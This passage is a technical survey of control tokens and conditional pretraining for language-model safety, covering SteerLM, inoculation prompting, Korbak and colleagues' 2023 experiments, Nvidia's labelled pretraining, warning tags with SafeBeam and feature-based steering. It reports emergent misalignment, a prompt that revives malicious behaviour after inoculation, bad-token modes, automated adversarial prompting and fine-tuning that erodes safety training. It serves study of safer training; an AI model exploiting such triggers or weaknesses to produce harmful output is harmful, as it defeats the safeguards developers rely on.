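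Nvidia's *HelpSteer* (2023) applied SteerLM to Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with grades from 0 to 4. Its follow-up, *HelpSteer2* (2024), acknowledges that the original training does not force answers to match the requested grades. The revised version samples several answers to each prompt and shifts the model towards those that match the request. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that a model trained with SteerLM drifted far from its starting point and reached a very high perplexity, but it used a reimplementation that differs from Nvidia's method in several ways.

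### Inoculation prompting

In all of these methods, the user asks for the good behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) instead ask for the bad behaviour during training. They fine-tune a model on text that shows an unwanted trait, after adding an instruction that asks for the trait, such as "You always speak in Spanish." They then leave the instruction out when the model is used.

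In one experiment, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, half of them in Spanish and half in French. On other kinds of prompt, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. They then repeated the training with the instruction above in front of the Spanish answers only. When prompted without the instruction, the new model never answered in Spanish.

Tan and colleagues rely on this effect, which Sennrich and colleagues tried to prevent by marking sentences at random. Their method goes beyond ordinary control tokens in that it also works when every training example has the trait. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capitals, and they added an instruction to speak Spanish to every example. When the fine-tuned model was not given the instruction, it answered in English, often still in capitals. The fine-tuning data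 contained no English answers, so the model must have kept this habit from its earlier training.

Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. For example, with invented numbers, if the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.5, the loss on that word falls from 4.61 to 0.69 before any training. That leaves much less pressure to change the model's general behaviour. The model therefore has to understand the instruction already, whereas an arbitrary control token acquires its meaning from the training data. In a test with insecure code, a meaningless string and a similar instruction that did not mention the flaw both failed.

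Inoculation also needs less labelling. Training a model on insecure code can make it behave maliciously on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this effect by putting one sentence, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", before every example. They did not have to grade each example, though a developer still has to guess which trait the model will learn from the data.

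As with control tokens, the unwanted behaviour stays in the model, and a prompt can bring it out. After the inoculated training on insecure code, the model could still give malicious answers on other subjects when told "You write insecure code", even though that instruction had not appeared in training and does not ask for malice.

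## Good and bad tokens throughout pretraining: the 2023 experiment

Quark and SteerLM added score tokens to models already pretrained on web text. Korbak and colleagues tested whether it is better to score the pretraining text itself, so that a model doesn't first learn to write insults and then have to unlearn them. They used general text and code, whereas Xu and colleagues had used dialogue in 2020, and they compared the tokens with four other ways of using the same kind of scores.

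### Three tasks and their labellers

Every model had the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, the most efficient amount for that size by the scaling laws of the time. Two of the three tasks used 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books and other writing. The third used 1.5 million Python files from GitHub.

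A labeller gave each segment a score, and lower was better:

- For toxicity, the classifier Detoxify estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic. It had learned from short online comments, so the team split the documents into sentences first.
- For personal information, a program called Scrubadub counted the items it found per character. It uses fixed patterns for email addresses, phone numbers, credit card numbers and the like, and a small trained model for the names of people, places and organisations.
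- For Python style, a checker called pycodestyle counted violations of PEP8, the language's official style guide, per character of each line.

The phrase "human preferences" in the paper's title describes these scores only loosely. People rated the comments used to train Detoxify, but the Python checker applies fixed rules, and nobody rated the pretraining text. The measure of personal information is so broad that a sentence about Napoleon's birth in Corsica would score badly, although it reveals nothing private.

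### Five objectives

Ordinary pretraining maximizes the total log-probability of the tokens in the corpus. Korbak and colleagues tested five alternatives.

Conditional training puts a "good" or "bad" token before each segment, depending on whether its score meets a threshold, and maximises the same sum.

Filtering averages the scores over each document and discards the documents with the worst averages. The model trains on the rest repeatedly until it has seen the full 3.32 billion tokens. Korbak and colleagues said in the discussion under their forum post about the paper that they kept the best quarter of the documents, so the model saw each one about four times.

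Unlikelihood training treats good segments in the ordinary way. For each token in a bad segment, it maximises

α · log(1 − p)

where p is the model's probability for that token and α is a weight. With α at 1, a token with a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds only 0.01. The model therefore learns to avoid the words of bad segments. The penalty applies to every word, including "the" and "you", so harmless words suffer along with the insults.

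Reward-weighted regression keeps all the text but gives bad segments less weight. If s is a segment's score, its log-probability counts with the weight

exp(−s / β)

where a smaller β makes the weighting harsher. For toxicity, the team's chosen β was 1. Since s cannot exceed 1, the weight never falls below 0.37, and the most abusive sentence in the corpus still counts for more than a third as much as a clean one. For the other two tasks they chose a β of 10. A segment would need more than one violation in every ten characters for its weight to fall below 0.99, so by this formula the method is almost the same as ordinary training.

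Advantage-weighted regression compares each score with what the model expected. An extra output of the network predicts the segment's score, v, at every token, and the weight becomes

exp((v − s) / β)

If a sentence has a toxicity of 0.9 and β is 1, it gets a weight of 0.90 in a hostile thread, where the network predicts a toxicity of 0.8, but only 0.43 in a polite article, where the network predicts 0.05. The method mainly discourages toxic text that is unexpected in its context, so a model trained this way can still respond abusively to abuse.

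### A strict threshold

The team tried several thresholds for each task and kept the one that gave the best combination of clean output and general ability. They settled on these limits:

| Task | Highest score for a "good" token | Highest average score for a document to pass the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.00056 | 0.00078 |
| Personal information | 0 | 0.000286 |
| Python style | 0 | 0.00236 |

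The limit for toxicity meant that a sentence got the good token only if Detoxify put its chance of being toxic at about 1 in 1,800 or less. In the forum discussion, Korbak and colleagues said they tended to use the good token for only about the safest 5% of sentences and the bad token for the rest. That figure presumably describes the toxicity task, because with a limit of zero the data alone determine how many segments qualify.

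Such a strict limit may make the good token more effective, as with Quark's top band. It also means most text under the bad token is harmless. The team reported on the forum that their models tended to write toxic text when given the bad token, but not always. They had not systematically compared the models' abilities under the two tokens. One participant worried that a user could switch a released model to its bad mode, and suggested deleting the token before release, as Lu and colleagues had proposed for Quark. The team replied that a developer could go further and block the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to the token.

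Korbak and colleagues explain in their appendix that they left the control token off a random 1% of sentences because they planned to test the models on text by GPT-3, which contains no such tokens. GPT-3 is an OpenAI model 1,400 times as large as theirs. Omitting these tokens slightly improved the models' results on GPT-3's text and made almost no difference to how clean their own output was.

The other choice was how to use the tokens during generation. The software put one good token at the start of each text. For toxicity and personal information, it then blocked both tokens, so every later sentence began without one. Only 1% of sentences in training had begun that way. For Python, it blocked only the bad token, so the model could write a good token before each new line, and a script removed these tokens afterwards.

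### Cleaner text from an empty page

Each model generated 4,096 texts of up to 128 tokens without a prompt, and the labeller scored them. For toxicity, the average score, which the team call the misalignment score, was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with conditional training, about 13 times lower. Measures of the most toxic outputs were also about ten times lower with conditional training.

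Even so, texts generated with the good token scored on average twice the maximum allowed for a good sentence in training. The comparison is rough, because the labeller scored whole texts here and single sentences in training, but it suggests that the model followed the token only approximately.

The scores for conditional training and filtering were still falling when training ended, with no clear plateau. Korbak and colleagues infer that more data would lower the scores further. Their curves support this for somewhat longer training, but the researchers did not test it.

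As with Quark, the same labellers labelled the training data and graded the output, so an insult that Detoxify misses would go unnoticed in both. The team report no human ratings that could reveal such mistakes. In their forum post, Korbak and colleagues accept that such labellers are limited and open to exploitation, but reply that a developer can use the same method with better ones. They also expect less exploitation of the labeller's mistakes than with reinforcement learning, because conditional training does not push a model to maximise its score. That argument is reasonable for new exploits, but it does not address mistakes already in the labels.

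### The effect on general ability

To check that the cleaner models could still write, the team measured how far their probabilities were from GPT-3's. They took 4,096 texts x written by GPT-3 and computed

distance = average of log( p_GPT-3(x) / p_model(x) )

A smaller distance from GPT-3 is better. For the Python models, the researchers measured the distance from Codex, an OpenAI model for code, instead. The measure favours ordinary training because GPT-3 also learned by imitating the web, whereas a model trained to give insults a low probability differs from GPT-3 by design.

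On toxicity, conditional training had the lowest misalignment score and the smallest distance from GPT-3 of the five methods. On the other two tasks, no method beat it on both measures, and it was the only method for which this was true on all three tasks. Filtering was the strongest competitor and, according to the paper's text, produced the cleanest Python, although one caption calls conditional training strictly best there too. But on both Python and personal information, filtering was further from GPT-3 than any other method. The two regression methods lowered the misalignment scores only slightly and lost a good deal of ability. Unlikelihood training worked well on toxicity but made little difference on the other tasks.

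The toxicity result is good evidence that training on text marked with one token also helps the model when it is given the other. The team measured the distance with the good token in front. If only about 5% of the sentences carried that token, the model must have learned most of its English from sentences marked as bad.

They also fine-tuned the models on eight tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and averaged the results:

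| Training | Toxicity models | Personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |
| (No pretraining) | 53.4 | 53.4 |

Conditional training scored within a point of ordinary training in both columns. The differences are about as large as the variation between repeated fine-tuning runs, and repeating the pretraining as well would probably add more variation. The GLUE tasks cover areas such as grammar, paraphrase and sentiment. They do not test whether the model learned anything useful about abuse from the abusive text it read, though such learning is a large part of the case for keeping that text.

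The very low scores of the two regressions on toxicity may be partly due to batch size. In those runs the team used batches 16 times as large as for the other methods, so the models received one sixteenth as many parameter updates. On personal information, where all the methods used the same batch size, both regressions did far better.

On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, conditional training was slightly more accurate than ordinary training for both kinds of model. The Python models were tested on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. There, ordinary training did better than almost all the alternatives, though filtering caught up when the models had 100 attempts at each problem. Filtering and the two regressions all matched or beat conditional training.

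The way the team ran HumanEval may have contributed to this. They put one good token at the start and then blocked both tokens, although nearly every line in training had begun with one of them, so the model had to write its programs in a format it had rarely seen. Another possible reason is that PEP8 concerns how code looks, such as its spacing and line length, so a model that follows it more closely does not necessarily write programs that work.

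### Sentence labels against document filters

The filter judged whole documents, while the tokens labelled individual sentences or lines. A document with one insult in fifty sentences could fail the filter, which would also remove the forty-nine clean sentences. Korbak and colleagues found that tokens worked better on segments than on whole documents, so some of the tokens' advantage over filtering may come from the finer labels rather than from labelling bad text instead of removing it.

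One Python result suggests that finer labels are not the whole explanation. For unlikelihood training on Python, the team chose an α of 0.01. With so small a weight, the method is close to a filter that ignores individual bad lines but keeps them as context. It reduced style violations only slightly.

The team also cites earlier research as evidence that filtering severely harms a model's abilities and can worsen social biases. In the team's own toxicity experiment, the filtered model scored only slightly lower on GLUE than the conditional one (71.0 against 71.4). Four passes through the best quarter of the data may have been enough for a model this small. A larger model needs far more text and would run short of clean documents sooner.

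### Ten rounds of attack

Generating text without a prompt is an easy test, as the experiments of 2020 had shown. The team therefore used InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that follows instructions, to write prompts designed to provoke bad output. Over ten rounds, InstructGPT wrote new prompts based on the most successful ones so far. The team ran this procedure ten times for each model.

Conditional training and filtering generally held up best. On toxicity and personal information, the conditional model's average score after ten rounds was as low as a tenth of the ordinary model's. According to the forum post by Korbak and colleagues, it was also much lower than the ordinary model's score after the first round.

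Unlikelihood training, though, was by far the most robust method on toxicity. The team confirmed this with a fixed set of difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and they name it as an exception to their main finding. The same model had very low accuracy on LAMBADA, so it may have been robust partly because it had become worse at continuing any text. On personal information, unlikelihood training was the least robust method and the only one that was not clearly better than ordinary training.

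For every method, the scores were still rising after ten rounds. Korbak and colleagues conclude that their models are more robust than ordinary ones but "not completely aligned or safe in all deployment scenarios".

The single most effective prompts give a less favourable picture than the averages. The table is based on examples in the appendix of the first preprint by Korbak and colleagues and gives the average score of a model's responses to the most damaging prompt listed:

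| Task | Ordinary training | Conditional training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal information | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Python style | 0.41 | 0.71 |

On toxicity, the conditional model was much safer than the ordinary one even with the worst prompt, although the unlikelihood model's figure was only 0.008. On the other two tasks, the worst prompt did more damage to the conditional model than to the ordinary one. The Python figures include violations in the prompt itself, so they partly measure the attacker's code, while the personal-information figures cover only the response. The conditional model's personal-information figure of 0.058 means it produced about one detected item every 17 characters.

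These are extreme values from a random search, and another search might give a different order. They still matter for safety because an attacker who finds one prompt that works can keep using it. The good token came before the attacker's prompt, so the model received a label for clean text followed by evidence against that label. The two-source example in the first section shows how a hostile context can outweigh a label when some training labels are wrong.

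### Adding the tokens late

Developers usually pretrain a model in the ordinary way and correct its behaviour afterwards. To imitate this, the team took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training and applied each of the five methods to the rest. They then compared the results with conditional training from the start. On personal information the misalignment scores were:

| When training used the labels | Misalignment score |
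|---|---|
| Throughout | 0.0013 |
| Last 50%, about 1.6 billion tokens | 0.0018 |
| Last 10%, about 330 million tokens | 0.0023 |

The paper's text misstates the amount of fine-tuning data behind the last of these figures. The version that Korbak and colleagues published at the ICML conference in July 2023 still attributes 0.0023 to fine-tuning on "3.3B tokens", as the first preprint did. That is the entire training budget, and the captions and the description of the method both indicate about 330 million tokens. Korbak and colleagues also describe labels throughout pretraining as "two to three times more effective" than the short fine-tuning run, but the ratio of 0.0023 to 0.0013 is about 1.8.

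The team report a large gap on toxicity as well. Training with labels throughout also gave the lowest score on Python style, but they claim a significant gap only for the other two tasks. Early labels also made models more resistant to attack. On personal information, the attacker needed ten rounds to raise the score of the model trained with labels throughout to the level that a model given labels only late in training reached after one.

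Even the shorter fine-tuning run used 10% of the training budget, which favoured fine-tuning, since the fine-tuning studies that the team cited used between 0.1% and 1.6%. But fine-tuning was also at a disadvantage, because a model that first sees the control tokens 90% of the way through training has to learn what they mean. The team gave the new tokens starting values close to the average of all the others, but the models still became noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens. That is almost a third of the shorter run, so the disruption may explain some of the gap.

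The comparison also changes two things at once, because the models that used labels throughout received them earlier and received two to ten times as many. Korbak and colleagues conclude that good behaviour is "closely tied to the quantity of human feedback" in training. In their forum post, they make a stronger claim about timing, the Fresh Start Hypothesis: "It is easier to learn desirable behavior than to forget undesirable behavior".

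Korbak and colleagues support this hypothesis by citing research in which language models retained much of their training data while learning new tasks, and larger models retained more. If that also applies to bad habits, correcting them late will become harder as models grow. But the researchers say they have no strong evidence for the hypothesis, and that the effect may not carry over to fine-tuning that actively pushes a model to forget, as theirs did.

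### The missing comparison with reinforcement learning

The late-correction runs used the same five methods as the pretraining runs, and none used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which the developers of assistants such as ChatGPT relied on. Korbak and colleagues say in a footnote that they tried reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but left it out because its results were not competitive with their other fine-tuning runs. In the forum post, they say they concentrated on supervised fine-tuning to make the comparison fairer.

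Both explanations may be true, but the omission weakens the claim that grading the pretraining text beats standard practice. Reinforcement learning is hard to tune, and a poor result with a 124-million-parameter model could reflect the model's size or the settings. Lu and colleagues had good results with it on a larger GPT-2, where PPO came close to Quark on toxicity. The experiment supports conclusions about whether to start conditional training early or late, but not about how conditional training compares with reinforcement learning.

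Korbak and colleagues do not present their method as a replacement. They expect it to need more feedback than reinforcement learning to produce a usable assistant, and suggest that it could reduce the amount of reinforcement learning required afterwards. They also think that it may be safer in very capable models, for several reasons:

- The model remains a predictor of web text, which makes its behaviour easier to reason about.
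- Web text rarely describes people choosing catastrophic outcomes, so a model that stays close to it should rarely do so either.
- The model cannot influence its own training data, because all of the data exist before training starts. (This is not true of Quark, which learns from its own samples.)
- Predicting the next token is a simple, short-sighted goal, so training may be less likely to produce a model that pursues long-term aims of its own.

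Another of their arguments compares conditional training with quantilization, a proposal for limiting the risks of powerful optimisers. A quantilizer chooses at random from, say, the best 5% of options instead of always taking the single best one, which might be best only because of a flaw in the scoring. A perfectly trained model with a good token does something similar. For any sentence x,

p(x | good) = p(x and good) / p(good) ≤ p(x) / p(good)

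If 5% of sentences carry the good token, conditioning on it can make a sentence at most 20 times as likely as in ordinary text. A sentence that the labeller wrongly marks as good, but that is one in a billion on the web, therefore stays at or below one in 50 million. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, although a penalty for moving away from the original model also discourages large increases. The limit applies to each sentence separately, so it loosens over a long text, where each new sentence under a good token can multiply the increase by up to 20.

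The team ask readers to treat these ideas as hypotheses. Their experiments can't distinguish between them, because a model with 124 million parameters is far too weak to plan or deceive.

### The size of the models

In the forum discussion, a participant asked whether the results would hold for models with billions of parameters. Korbak and colleagues replied, "We're not sure", but added that the steady improvement with more data might be weak evidence for a similar improvement with larger models.

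A larger model could make control tokens work better or worse. It can learn finer distinctions between good and bad text, which should make the token more precise. But it is also better at inferring from a hostile prompt what kind of text comes next, which can weaken the token's effect. By June 2023, Korbak and colleagues had revised their paper to cite a much larger test, in which Google obtained good results on toxicity for its PaLM 2 model with control tokens on only a fraction of the pretraining data.

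## Control tokens for safety in larger pretraining runs

Toxicity tokens had been used in small research models before Google used them in PaLM 2, a commercial model described in a technical report of May 2023. That same month, Rallio (2023) cited PaLM 2 as a precedent in *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, a note for the open-data organisation LAION. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), mentions PaLM 2 in a discussion of cost, because Google marked only a fraction of the pretraining data, while Korbak and colleagues had marked nearly all of theirs.

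Neither Rallio nor the thesis gives figures for PaLM 2, but other teams have published detailed results for smaller models. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at Nvidia labelled text for toxicity. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues scattered a warning tag through unsafe text. Castillo and colleagues used hundreds of labels instead of the usual two.

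| Team | Parameters | Training text, in tokens | Text with a label | Labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prabhumoye and colleagues | 357 million to 8.3 billion | Up to 300 billion | 21% or 35% | Perspective API |
| Rallio | 3, 7 and 20 billion | Up to 4 billion, after ordinary pretraining | All | Fine-tuned language model |
| Maini and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 600 billion | All text judged unsafe | Two classifiers |
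| Castillo and colleagues | 3 billion | 500 billion (54 billion, repeated) | All | Features from another model's internal activity |

### Plain sentences as labels

The Nvidia study and the first preprint by Korbak and colleagues both appeared in February 2023, but Nvidia's largest model had 67 times as many parameters. The Nvidia team believed they were the first to add toxicity information to pretraining data without filtering any of it, but Xu and colleagues had done this for dialogue in 2020.

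They cut the training text into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each one with Perspective API. About 4% of samples scored 0.5 or more, and 35% scored below 0.1. They then tried two kinds of label on these two groups, leaving everything in between unmarked:

- **INST** puts a sentence in front of the sample, such as "This is a non-toxic post." The team picked one of three wordings at random and labelled 90% of the samples in each group.
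- **MEDA** puts "toxicity: 0.1" in front of half of the clean samples and "toxicity: 0.5" in front of 90% of the toxic ones.

For comparison, they trained a filtered model on data in which non-toxic samples replaced the toxic 4%. They tested all the models on the 100,000 prompts of RealToxicityPrompts, adding the label for clean text before each prompt for the labelled models. They then measured the probability that a model produced at least one toxic text in 25 attempts. The table shows how far each method lowered that probability compared with ordinary training.

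| Method | Average of four smaller models | 8.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 17% | 19.6% |
| MEDA | 54% | – |
| INST | 61.3% | 69.5% |

Korbak and colleagues were unsure whether their results would hold in models with billions of parameters. The Nvidia results suggest that labels remain effective at that size, at least with fixed prompts not adapted to the model.

The comparison with filtering was tilted towards the labels, because the filter let through everything with a score below 0.5, while the "non-toxic" sentence marked only samples below 0.1. Gehman and colleagues' 2020 comparison had the opposite imbalance, with a loosely defined token and strictly filtered text. The Nvidia team also tried stricter filters on their smallest model, with limits of 0.4 and 0.35. These did better than the original filter but worse than INST on the average of all their tests.

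Nearly all of the benefit depended on supplying the label, a sentence placed in front of the prompt. Without it, INST's reduction was 54 percentage points smaller. The study did not include a test of the ordinary model with the same sentence. A model can respond to plain English without special training, and Gao and colleagues later found that even a standard model wrote less toxic text after a Wikipedia address. Some of INST's advantage may therefore come from prompting.

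Two smaller experiments tested the design of the labels. When the team replaced MEDA's two values with exact scores to two decimal places, the reduction on their smallest model fell from 36% to 7%. Marking only a fraction of the data can work, but the average over all their tests improved each time they raised the share of clean samples carrying INST's sentence, from 11% to 50% to 90%.

The labels did little harm to general ability, as accuracy on five standard tests stayed within about 1% of ordinary training. The team also compared INST with published results for DExperts, a generation-time method that uses one model trained on clean text and another trained on toxic text. DExperts lowered the probability of toxic text slightly more (69.5%, compared with 63.5% for INST on a model of similar size), but it lowered accuracy on the standard tests by 15%, compared with 1.3% for INST.

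A common argument for labelling bad text instead of removing it is that a model should be able to recognise abuse. The Nvidia team tested this with four tasks, such as judging whether a post is offensive. The results give the argument only partial support. Filtering improved the scores by 2.5% on average and INST by 1.3%. In the largest models, the gains were 11.5% and 12.7% respectively. Filtering reduced detection scores by 8% when the team removed whole documents without replacing them, which suggests that the filtering method matters as much as the decision to filter.

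*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) compares both Nvidia methods with others on models with about a billion parameters. INST lowered one toxicity score from 41.4 to 19.0 but another only from 31.2 to 30.1, and the average loss rose from 2.60 to 2.73. The study's own method adds unlabeled toxic text from 4chan to the pretraining data, then steers the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text. Even weak steering reduced toxicity more than the labels did, with a lower loss. This suggests that a model may benefit from training on toxic text even without labels.

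### LAION's tagged documents

Rallio's note proposes much richer labels, similar to the content tags and film ratings that people already use. Each training example would start with a set of descriptive tags and a short synopsis. LAION fine-tuned an open language model with 20 billion parameters to write these labels from about 2,000 words of text.

The note's title is misleading in the terms used here, because LAION did conditional training but not conditional pretraining. It took three finished base models and trained them further on labelled examples, about two million for each of the two smaller models and 600,000 for the largest. At 2,048 tokens per example, that is at most about 4 billion tokens for each smaller model and 1.2 billion for the largest.

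The only evidence of control is a toy example, in which the labels turn the model into a helpful or a very unhelpful chatbot. Rallio reports no toxicity scores, standard tests or comparison with unlabelled training, and leaves developing a measure of how well the output matches the labels to future work. Rallio's main argument is that labels are more transparent, because auditors and users can read tags on documents, whereas most companies keep their instructions and reward models secret. This advantage requires the developer to publish the tags, and any readable label would have it, even one that controls the model poorly.

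### A warning tag inside unsafe text

Maini and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, combined labels with several other changes to the pretraining data. They first graded web text for safety from 0 (safe) to 5. One labeller was a language model with 7 billion parameters, and the other was a much smaller classifier. They kept the higher of the two grades because they preferred a false alarm to a missed danger. They then treated the text according to its grade:

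- For grades 1 to 3, a language model rewrote the text to explain the risks or the history behind it. The rewritten collection came to more than 100 billion tokens.
- For grades 4 and 5, a language model turned the text into conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request and explains why.
- It then rewrote those conversations as articles of moral education.

They also inserted a tag meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random positions in unsafe text, but never in safe text. The tags amounted to 5% of the unsafe text's length, which worked better than 3% or 10% in preliminary comparisons.

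This tag works differently from the control tokens described so far. Nobody supplies it to request anything, and there is no tag for good text. The model learns to predict where the tag might appear, and a program reads that prediction while the model writes. The method, called SafeBeam, is a form of beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at once:

1. The program extends each candidate with several likely next tokens.
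2. For each extended candidate, the model computes the probability that the warning tag would come next.
3. The program discards the half of the candidates with the highest probabilities.
4. Of the rest, it keeps the ones that the model considers most likely as text, and repeats the process.

A short calculation shows what the program is reading. Let q be the model's estimate of the probability that the text so far comes from an unsafe document. Since about one position in twenty in such documents holds the tag, the model should give the tag a probability of roughly

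0.05 × q

The tag therefore lets the model classify its own output. However, the absence of tags is also evidence that a text is safe, because an unsafe text has only about a 10% chance (0.95⁴⁵) of running for 45 tokens without one. In a long text without tags, a well-trained model should therefore give the tag a very low probability, even if the content is harmful. SafeBeam partly avoids this problem because it compares candidates of the same length and only has to rank them.

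The problem would matter more for a method suggested in the forum post *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, a response to the 2023 experiment. The post proposes tags for behaviour such as deceit, and suggests monitoring a tag's probability to detect attacks on the model. With tags scattered at random, a fixed alarm threshold would become less sensitive as the text grew longer.

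SafeBeam also discards half of the candidates regardless of what they contain. If all of them are harmful, the survivors will be too.

### What the tag contributed

The main measure was how often a model complied with harmful requests. After ordinary safety fine-tuning, all the models looked about equally safe. The team then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which has nothing to do with safety but is known to weaken safety training. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded afterwards:

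| Training | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with grade 0 | 43.8% |
| Grade 0 and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with the warning tag | About 8% |
| Ordinary pretraining, with the tag only in fine-tuning | About 30% |

The rewritten data account for the fall from 38.8% to 20.0%. The rest of the fall comes from the tag and apparently also from SafeBeam, since SafeBeam needs the tag to work. The models pretrained with the tag also saw tagged examples during fine-tuning. The team do not report results for a model trained with the tag but without the rewritten data, so the tag's effect on its own is unknown.

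Maini and colleagues conclude that the tag has to be present from pretraining, because adding it only in fine-tuning left a rate almost four times as high. That comparison exaggerates the benefit of early tagging if "standard pretraining" means raw web text, as it does elsewhere in the paper, because the late-tagged model would then also lack the rewritten data. Comparing the relative reductions is fairer, and early tagging still did better. The early tag lowered the rate from 20.0% to about 8%, a reduction of 60%, while the late tag lowered it from 38.8% to about 30%, a reduction of roughly a quarter.

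Training only on the safest text made the model slightly less safe than training on everything. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. Their result is clearer evidence against filtering than the Nvidia results, though the two teams used different measures. The Nvidia team measured how toxic the models' continuations were, while Maini and colleagues counted harmful requests that succeeded after a further round of training.

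The rewritten data did not lower scores on standard tests, which averaged 42.9%, compared with 42.8% for raw text. The evidence on excessive refusal is less clear. Maini and colleagues mention "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal" in their introduction, but their results show no apparent loss of helpfulness on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

### Starting the tags later

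Some of the same researchers then tested when these measures should begin (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*). They again trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. In three models, they introduced the rewritten data and tags at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%, and used only safe text until then. They trained a fourth model on safe text throughout.

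With SafeBeam, the models that had seen the tags from the start were the safest after pretraining, after safety fine-tuning and after the mathematics training. Sam and colleagues suggest that SafeBeam depends on a reliable link between the tag and unsafe text, and that longer exposure strengthens this link. They found some support for this in the last layer's activity, from which a simple classifier could separate safe from unsafe text most accurately when the tags had been present throughout.

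With ordinary generation, which ignores the tag, introducing the tag after 20% or 60% of pretraining usually gave the safest model. The same was true with SafeBeam when prompts had been optimised to break each model. The best time to introduce a tag therefore depends on how the developer will use it and what kind of attack they expect. Using tags from the start also made SafeBeam refuse harmless requests slightly more often, though the answers it did give were more helpful.

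These results do not contradict the Fresh Start Hypothesis of Korbak and colleagues, that learning good behaviour is easier than forgetting bad behaviour. In their late runs, the model had first trained on ordinary web text, including abuse, whereas here it had first trained on safe text and so had little bad behaviour to forget. As in the 2023 experiment, an earlier start also meant more labelled text. Sam and colleagues point out that more labelled text did not consistently make the models safer, so quantity alone cannot explain the differences.

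### Hundreds of features in a separate channel

A developer who uses a single warning tag has to decide before pretraining what counts as unsafe. If that definition is wrong, or another property becomes important later, the developer has to restart the whole run. Castillo and colleagues tried to avoid this in their 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, by labelling the text with a broad set of features.

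The features came from another model, Google's Gemma 3. They were extracted with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. This one has 65,536 features. A language model removed those that were unclear, and further steps merged similar ones and selected the groups that best covered the training text. This left 844 features, each with a description in words. The labels for a segment of about 256 tokens list some features that are present and some that are absent.

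A separate network, the encoder, reads the labels, which don't appear in the text. The part of the model that generates text can use the encoder's output at every word, but the text cannot change that output. An ordinary control token is in the same stream of text as the prompt, so a hostile prompt can compete with it. The separate encoder is meant to stop such a prompt from overriding the label.

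The team also joined pieces of different documents together during training. This made the earlier text less useful for predicting what came next, and the labels more useful. If the user supplies no labels, the model predicts the features of its next segment and uses those. The user can steer the model by changing the features, with either a set of example texts or a one-sentence description of what they want.

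The main tests measured whether a requested concept stayed in the model's replies when an attacker added text designed to remove it. A language model scored the concept's presence from 0 to 2. The comparison models were Pythia, an open model of similar size, and two stronger open models, Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3, each trained on more than 20 times as much text as Mancelle. The team fine-tuned two versions of Pythia on their own steered conversations. In the table, both attackers see only the model's replies:

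| Model and steering method | Concept score kept, first attack | Concepts lost, second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mancelle, features from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 |
| Mancelle, features from a description | 88% | 1 of 33 |
| Pythia, fine-tuned to follow instructions about the concept | 85% | 21 of 47 |
| Pythia, fine-tuned to follow a list of features | 73% | 11 of 33 |
| Qwen2.5, ordinary prompt | 26% | – |
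| SmolLM3, ordinary prompt | 19% | – |

The results of the first attack alone would be weak evidence for changing pretraining. Fine-tuning on steered conversations brought Pythia to 85%, close to Mancelle's 88%, and this version followed the requested concept more strongly than Mancelle when there was no attack. The gap was much larger under the second attack, in which the attacker had access to the model's internals but could still act only through the input. Mancelle kept 81% of its score, while the two fine-tuned versions of Pythia kept between 33% and 42%.

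Pythia and Mancelle differ in their training data and design, so the team also trained a smaller pair of models on the same data with the same recipe. Mancelle-400M has 412 million parameters, and its ordinary counterpart has 399 million. After the attacks, Mancelle-400M scored between 1.25 and 1.50 for the requested concept, while the best method on the ordinary model scored at most 0.83.

This is good evidence for the whole design, but it does not show which part matters, because the labels, the separate encoder and the joined documents were tested together. Training a model with the same features as ordinary tokens in its text, from the start of pretraining, would show whether the separate channel is necessary. The nearest equivalent is the version of Pythia that was given a list of features, but it received them only in fine-tuning.

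Mancelle's steering was about as vulnerable as other methods to an attacker who could write directly into the model's internal activity, and one such attack removed most of the steering's effect. The team acknowledge that a hostile text might also influence the features the model predicts for itself, though they expect this to require access to the model's internals. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Mancelle scored 35.0%, against 38.6% for Pythia and 57.0% for Qwen2.5. The team attribute the gap with Pythia to repeating the same text almost ten times, which they did partly because labelling was expensive.

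The team also tested control in general, using concepts from a standard collection for testing steering, and did not measure how often Mancelle complies with harmful requests. To use this control for safety, a developer would still have to decide which features to hold fixed and prevent users from changing them.

### What developers disclose about finished models

Google disclosed that it used control tokens in pretraining PaLM 2. The Nvidia study describes research models and does not show whether the company used such labels in its products. The university experiments do not show product use either.

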